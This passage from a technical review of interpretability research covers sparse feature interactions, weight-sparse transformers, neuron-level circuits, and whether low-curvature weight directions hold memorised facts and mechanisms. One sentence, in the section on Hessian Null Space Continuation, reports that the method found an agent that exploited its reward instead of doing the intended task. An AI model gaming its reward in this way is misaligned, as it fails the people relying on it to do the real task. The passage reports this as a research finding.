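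One objection to LIB, which concerned attention, was that derivatives can miss the effects of large changes. Farnik and colleagues' method doesn't cover attention, but in the MLP they tested, this was rarely a problem. When they subtracted 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In Pythia-70m, most of the exceptions involved output features that suddenly switched off. The Jacobian leaves out inactive output features, so it misses any that a change in the input would switch on.

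*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's sparse features to predict those of the next layer, with the aim of making features easier to follow through the network. The method doesn't test whether interactions are sparse, because a feature can be predictable and still depend on hundreds of others.

### Training models with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built sparsity into the model during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every optimiser step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The nodes in their circuit graphs are individual neurons, attention channels and residual stream coordinates, and every nonzero weight is an edge.

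Weight sparsity removes much of the freedom to change coordinates. In an ordinary transformer with the normalisation gains folded in, any rotation of the residual stream gives an equivalent model. In a sparse model, a general rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero, although reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs keeps the zeros. A single coordinate is therefore much less arbitrary than in a dense model.

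Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 while holding every other node at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so the circuit leaves out most of their connections.

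A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model and dense models of similar capability both failed in this way. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's size alone. But the main components have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components left out of the description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without data from the task.

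Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance, so those nodes were necessary. This doesn't prove that the full model uses them the way the isolated circuit does. The search looks for any small set of nodes that performs the task while the others are held at their averages, and it rescales and shifts the final outputs. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

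Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its capability and its circuits. But scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable is still difficult, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models to reach the frontier.

They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one by training *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and MLP. The training rewards cases where each model works well with activations translated from the other. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark after it had opened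 with a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that some sparse channels correspond to useful directions in the dense model, but not that the dense model has the same sparse circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in sparse models have a clear role. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies such tokens. They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it mattered. A weight passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

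| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so they give the cleanest comparison. The sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from noisy measurements in dense models, where a single weight usually has a very small effect. The result supports a connection between sparse weights and readable parts, although at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, and those that passed have descriptions only of when they matter, not of what they compute.

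Circuits in sparse vision models had about 2.5 times fewer edges than circuits in dense ones, but neither the neurons nor the sparse autoencoder features were consistently easier to interpret.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, made in most work on features, that individual neurons are the wrong coordinates for a language model. They argue that neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured an MLP's outputs, which the model writes to the residual stream, instead of its hidden activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This result fits the earlier point that an MLP's hidden neurons have a privileged basis.

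The second change was a better attribution method, *RelP*, which replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones that give the same values on the current input. For example, it treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on two contrasting inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the output in this linear model.

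Llama's MLPs multiply two signals, and RelP halves the gradient through each. Suppose a neuron outputs z·σ(z)·u, where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. If z = 2 and u = 3, the output is about 5.28. Multiplying each signal by its ordinary gradient gives contributions of 6.54 and 5.28, which add up to more than twice the output. RelP holds σ(z) constant and halves both gradients, so each signal contributes 2.64 and the contributions add up to the output. Integrated gradients can also give a correct total, but Arora and colleagues needed 10 backward passes to approximate it, while RelP needs one.

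They tested both methods on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to produce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. With RelP, circuits built from hidden neurons were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

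The connections between these neurons were much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per starting neuron, to preserve just over 80% of the preference. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they count at most 500,000 candidates, so it is at least 20%. The "sparse" in the title therefore mainly describes the number of neurons.

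Arora and colleagues also examined how a version of Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used RelP to find 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These tests show that some neurons have understandable effects, but the other 234 may be harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

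These results weaken the case against using neurons as coordinates inside an MLP. They don't remove the need for better coordinates in the residual stream, where LIB looked for features in language models. Individual coordinates there, as in MLP outputs, gave much larger circuits. The results also make hidden neurons an important baseline for any method that learns new features.

### What each method counts as sparse

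The methods differ in what they count and in whether anyone trained for sparsity:

| Method | Nodes | Edges | Counted over | Trained for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | Directions in a basis | Average size of a feature's contribution | The whole dataset | Nothing |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Learned features, more than the layer's dimensions | Derivatives between active features | One token at a time | The features |
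| Weight-sparse transformers | Neurons, attention channels and residual coordinates | Nonzero weights | The whole model, then one task | The model |
| Neuron circuits | Hidden MLP neurons | Contributions from one neuron to another | One input at a time | Nothing |

An edge count for one input can be very different from a count for the whole dataset. Suppose an output feature depends on 2 of 100 input features on each input, and every input feature matters equally often. A count for one input gives 2 edges, while LIB's root-mean-square average over the dataset would give 100, each about 14% as strong as when it is in use. In a forum post with the same title as the weight-sparse paper, leogao (2025) emphasises that the paper's circuits are "global rather than datapoint dependent", so the same circuit has to work for every example of a task.

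The results for Jacobian sparse autoencoders bear most directly on LIB's hypothesis because they concern interactions between neighbouring layers of an existing dense model. They suggest that sparse interactions are easier to find when there are more features than dimensions. But Farnik and colleagues also counted edges one token at a time and trained the features to make those edges sparse, so the larger number of features may not be the only reason for the improvement. Measuring edges between the same features across the whole dataset, as LIB does, would show how much of the sparsity remains.

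The neuron circuits are partial evidence against the hypothesis, since their edges were dense even for a simple grammatical task. However, circuits in another set of coordinates could have fewer edges.

Training weight-sparse transformers tests whether forcing a model to be sparse makes it easier to understand. These models could be entirely understandable even if no choice of features made the interactions in an ordinary model sparse.

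## Whether flat weight directions carry mechanisms

Discarding a flat direction is safe if the flatness comes from an exact symmetry. A direction that is flat only on average over a dataset may still matter a lot for a few inputs in the dataset or for inputs outside it.

### Behaviour too rare to affect the average

Suppose a language model knows a fact that it needs on one token in a million. Without this fact, the loss on that token rises by 5 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). The probability of the right token then falls by a factor of about 148, so the model has effectively forgotten the fact. But the average loss rises by only

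5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005.

A mechanism that improves every prediction by 0.0001 nats has twenty times this effect on the average loss, although nobody would notice its absence on any single token.

These small amounts can add up. When Apollo Research removed edges from the interaction graph, it let the loss rise by up to 0.1, which would allow a model to lose 20,000 such facts. A sample of text may also contain no sign of the fact. Apollo Research calculated its GPT-2 Jacobians on 512,000 tokens, and if the relevant tokens occur independently, a sample of this size has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

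This arithmetic shows that a flat direction could hold useful knowledge, but not that real models store knowledge this way.

### Deleting low-curvature weights from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this by deleting the flattest components of a model's weights. Bushnaq was one of the four researchers. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and calculated K-FAC's two Gram matrices for its MLP weights. With vᵢ for the eigenvectors of the gradient matrix and uⱼ for those of the activation matrix, a weight matrix W is the sum

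W = Σ Cᵢⱼvᵢuⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀWuⱼ.

The curvature of each component is the product of its two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues kept enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients Cᵢⱼ of the rest to zero. In the earlier K-FAC example, the four directions had curvatures of 4, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.001. The first accounts for 91% of the total, so this edit would delete the other three.

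They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model, then measured how often the model recited text it had memorised. One test gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. Another used 512 historical quotations and checked the last 8 tokens. The table compares the edit with two alternatives, deleting small singular values and *BalancedSubnet*, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

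| | Unedited | Low curvature deleted | Small singular values deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The flat components were clearly necessary for recitation. They also mattered for ordinary text, where removing them together raised perplexity by the equivalent of 0.18 nats per token, almost twice Apollo Research's limit.

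It is less clear that curvature is the best way to find these components. Deleting small singular values worked almost as well and needed no data. Curvature had a larger advantage in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit. But BalancedSubnet had slightly lower perplexity than the curvature edit in that model (25.41 compared with 26.53), so the abstract's claim that the curvature edit gives lower perplexity holds only for the larger model.

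Ranking components by curvature also ignores the size of their coefficients, which Le Cun and colleagues' saliency includes. In OLMo-2's MLPs, multiplying a neuron's "up" weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor can change which components the edit deletes.

### Facts, arithmetic and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on other tasks. These are some of the accuracies:

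| Task | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Questions about facts in PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| School mathematics problems in GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

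The edited model was worse at recalling facts, but it could still use a fact given in the prompt. On one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Accuracy fell more on facts that are probably rarer in the training data. It changed by a few points or not at all on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. We would expect this pattern from the calculation with one token in a million, although Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a proxy for frequency taken from an older OLMo model.

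The improvement in Boolean reasoning is weaker evidence. In the printed example, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, but still reaches the right answer because its last step combines this result with "and False". Average accuracy over the 27 tasks in BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell slightly from 49.9% to 47.5%, so the edit mostly preserved reasoning but didn't generally improve it.

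Earlier studies found that the loss around a memorised example is unusually sharp, which seems to contradict these results. Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss for each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, so these directions look flat on average. They say the examples' contributions largely cancel, but contributions to the Fisher matrix along a direction are never negative, so they can't cancel. Averaging dilutes them, as it does for any direction in which the loss is steep on very few inputs.

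The arithmetic results could mean that the model memorised particular sums, or that it uses a precise mechanism that few other inputs need. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If the second is right, the deleted directions would carry part of an algorithm as well as stored answers.

The experiments covered language models from only one family, and choosing which layers to edit required examples of memorised text. The paper also doesn't claim that the edits erased the memories, which may return with further training.

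### Flat directions that a network can do without

Some flat directions are useless or harmful. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, after giving 10% of its training images random labels. It could fit these labels only by memorising them. Deleting low-curvature components from its first and last MLPs had these effects:

| | Before | After |
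|---|---|---|
| Random labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels on the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The deleted components here contributed to a mechanism that mainly reproduced mistakes. A language model's rare facts are more often worth keeping, so similar edits can improve one model and damage another.

Bushnaq and colleagues' modular-addition example also supports deletion, because deleting parts of the network lowers its loss. Pruning supports it too, since Le Cun and colleagues' digit network worked almost as well without most of its parameters.

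That result doesn't show that the deleted parameters did nothing, because retraining let the remaining ones compensate for the loss. Pruning tests also usually report average performance. A test set of 10,000 examples will probably contain no example of a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, so a pruned network could lose the behaviour without its score changing. The case for discarding flat directions is therefore strongest for small tasks like modular addition, where one can check every possible input.

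### Where training lowers the loss

If flat directions were irrelevant to learning, gradient descent should work just as well when restricted to the steep ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that seemed to support this idea. They trained image classifiers and measured the share of the gradient that lay in the *dominant subspace*, spanned by the Hessian's k steepest eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. Early in training, this share rose to nearly 1. In a handwritten-digit classifier with about 90,000 weights, almost all of the gradient lay in ten directions. The subspace changed little after the first hundred or so steps.

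Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly in this subspace. To first order, a step using only the dominant part of such a gradient should lower the loss almost as much as the full step.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*. They trained three small networks, including a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences, until the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length. If they then kept only the dominant part of every update, the loss stopped falling, but if they kept only the rest, called the *bulk*, it fell as fast as in ordinary training, even though most of each update was missing. Two of the networks were only 53% and 69% accurate at the switch, so the effect wasn't limited to the end of training.

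Their explanation uses the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length is in the steep x direction. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.125 from y. Noise from small training batches keeps pushing x away from zero, and the large gradient pushes it back. The steps along x therefore mostly undo noise, while the small steps along y make lasting progress. When Song and colleagues switched to gradients calculated on all the training data, the gradient quickly left the dominant subspace, as expected if small-batch noise causes the alignment. With large learning rates, the gradient can stay aligned with the subspace even without this noise, but the aligned part still doesn't lower the loss.

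Later experiments also support the importance of the bulk. *BSFA* (2025) shows that changing the size of the bulk updates markedly affects training speed, while changing the size of the dominant updates has little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. However, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) finds that training in the bulk alone is often unstable at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which each kind of update lowers the expected loss, so steps in the dominant subspace are sometimes useful.

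However, the bulk contains everything outside the few steepest directions, including many directions with moderate curvature, so it is broader than the set of flattest directions. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise digits and differentiated its final weights with respect to its initial ones. Along about 3,000 directions, training left small changes to the initial weights almost unaltered. Training confined to these directions made no progress, but it worked when confined to about 300 directions along which the original training had partly corrected such changes.

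These experiments use different definitions and networks, but together they suggest that much of the learning happens in the directions between the few steepest and the thousands of flattest. A method that kept only the steepest few would therefore discard directions needed for training.

### Inputs outside the training data

Belrose and Scherlis also tested whether the 3,000 directions were flat on unfamiliar inputs. They changed the final weights along each direction and measured the effect on the predictions. The effect was almost zero on ordinary test images, but on images of random noise it was about as large as the effect of changes along other directions. Inverting the colours of the test images also removed most of the difference between these directions and the others.

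This agrees with Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' finding that far more weight directions affect a network's outputs on noise than on real images. Random noise is an extreme test, though, and has no right answer. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) provides more realistic evidence by comparing a classifier's curvature on familiar images and on somewhat different ones. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was 2.1 times as high on the unfamiliar images for a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and 1.7 times as high for one trained on 1,000. But a few steep directions can dominate this sum, so the increase doesn't prove that flat directions became steep.

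Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, checked whether moving through a flat region changes a network's internal mechanism. Their method alternates between moving the weights a short way along directions with very low curvature and using gradient descent to restore the original outputs on a fixed set of inputs. It recalculates the flat directions when the outputs drift too far.

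They applied it to a recurrent network with 64 units that had to remember three binary values. The original network stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same when there is no input. After a long walk through the flat region, the fixed points had disappeared. Instead, the activity kept moving within eight separate regions, mostly along directions that don't affect the output. Both networks were over 99.9% accurate on the task.

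Huang and colleagues designed other walks to make the network as different as possible from the original. One produced a network that recovered less well from disturbances to its activity, and another produced a network whose memories drifted during long delays. In a simple simulated world for AI safety research, their method also found an agent that exploited its reward instead of doing the intended task.

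No single straight flat direction connects these networks, because the restoring steps bend the path. They are still a problem for an approach that treats networks with the same outputs on a dataset as equivalent. The behavioural loss would be almost the same for the two memory networks, so it can't show which way of storing memories a network uses. The difference could matter for predicting what the network will do after a longer delay.

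Weight decay may remove some unused directions during training, as Bushnaq and colleagues argued. But Belrose and Scherlis' network kept thousands of directions that affected its output on noise inputs. Huang and colleagues changed the weights after training, when weight decay was no longer acting.

### Fine-tuning and editing

Some editing methods rely on the assumption that changes along flat directions are harmless. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that a model can learn new facts without damaging its other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies the same idea to both learning and unlearning. If every allowed direction has curvature of at most κ, and the change to a layer has length r, K-FAC predicts that the change adds at most ½κr² to the loss on the data to be preserved. With κ = 0.001, this bound is 0.0005 for a change of length 1, but 0.2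 for a change of length 20.

With these methods, a flat direction may not stay unused. Once an edit has stored a fact there, the direction may still look flat on the original data, so a later edit could overwrite the fact if curvature is estimated from that data alone. When edits are made one after another, *CrispEdit* therefore aims to preserve the earlier edits as well as the model's original abilities.

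Reinforcement learning may also favour flat directions. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. This training left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for training on example answers. The low precision of the stored numbers exaggerates the difference, because it hides very small updates.

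The updates tended to avoid the *principal weights*, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Training only these weights with reinforcement learning gave the worst results, while training only small weights outside this group worked nearly as well as training all the weights. Zhu and colleagues theorize that the directions the updates avoid are steep and the ones they follow are flat. But their principal weights come from singular vectors, which needn't match the directions of high curvature. For example, if a matrix has a large singular value along a direction where activations are always tiny, the corresponding weight direction can still be flat.

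Separate training runs normally updated many of the same weights, but this overlap disappeared when Zhu and colleagues first rotated the weights in a way that preserved the model's function. The location of the updates therefore depends partly on the parameterisation, even when the updates improve the model.

### Ranking directions by average effect

The local interaction basis (LIB) could initially keep a rare feature. Suppose a feature is 1 on one token in a million and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 10⁻⁶, far above LIB's default cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵. But if the next layer is the last and the feature feeds a unit there with weight 1, the edge between them has a root-mean-square size of only 0.001. With the same weight, a feature that is either 1 or −1 on every token has an edge of size 1. The sparsity test removes the smallest edges first, so the rare feature would be among the first to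 lose its connection.

Rare features can also be hard to separate. If a thousand of them are equally rare and have equally large effects on separate units, their eigenvalues are almost equal, so LIB may mix them even if the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

Methods that look for different important directions on each input, such as L3D and VPD, are better suited to rare mechanisms. They still need examples of the behaviour, and because their training loss is averaged over many inputs, an error on one token in a million adds little to that loss.

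Changing the data can help more than changing the cutoff. *Moir* (2026) makes this point about several methods for editing facts, which protect a model's existing knowledge using a Gram matrix of activations. The texts chosen for this matrix determine how the size of a change is measured. For example, a direction that is flat on general web text could be steep on questions about company executives.

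Targeted data also need less compute. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens of ordinary text would appear about ten times in 10 million tokens. Computing LIB's Jacobians for that many tokens would take about 470 GPU-hours at the speed of Apollo Research's GPT-2 calculation, whereas a few hundred texts chosen for the behaviour could contain more examples of it.
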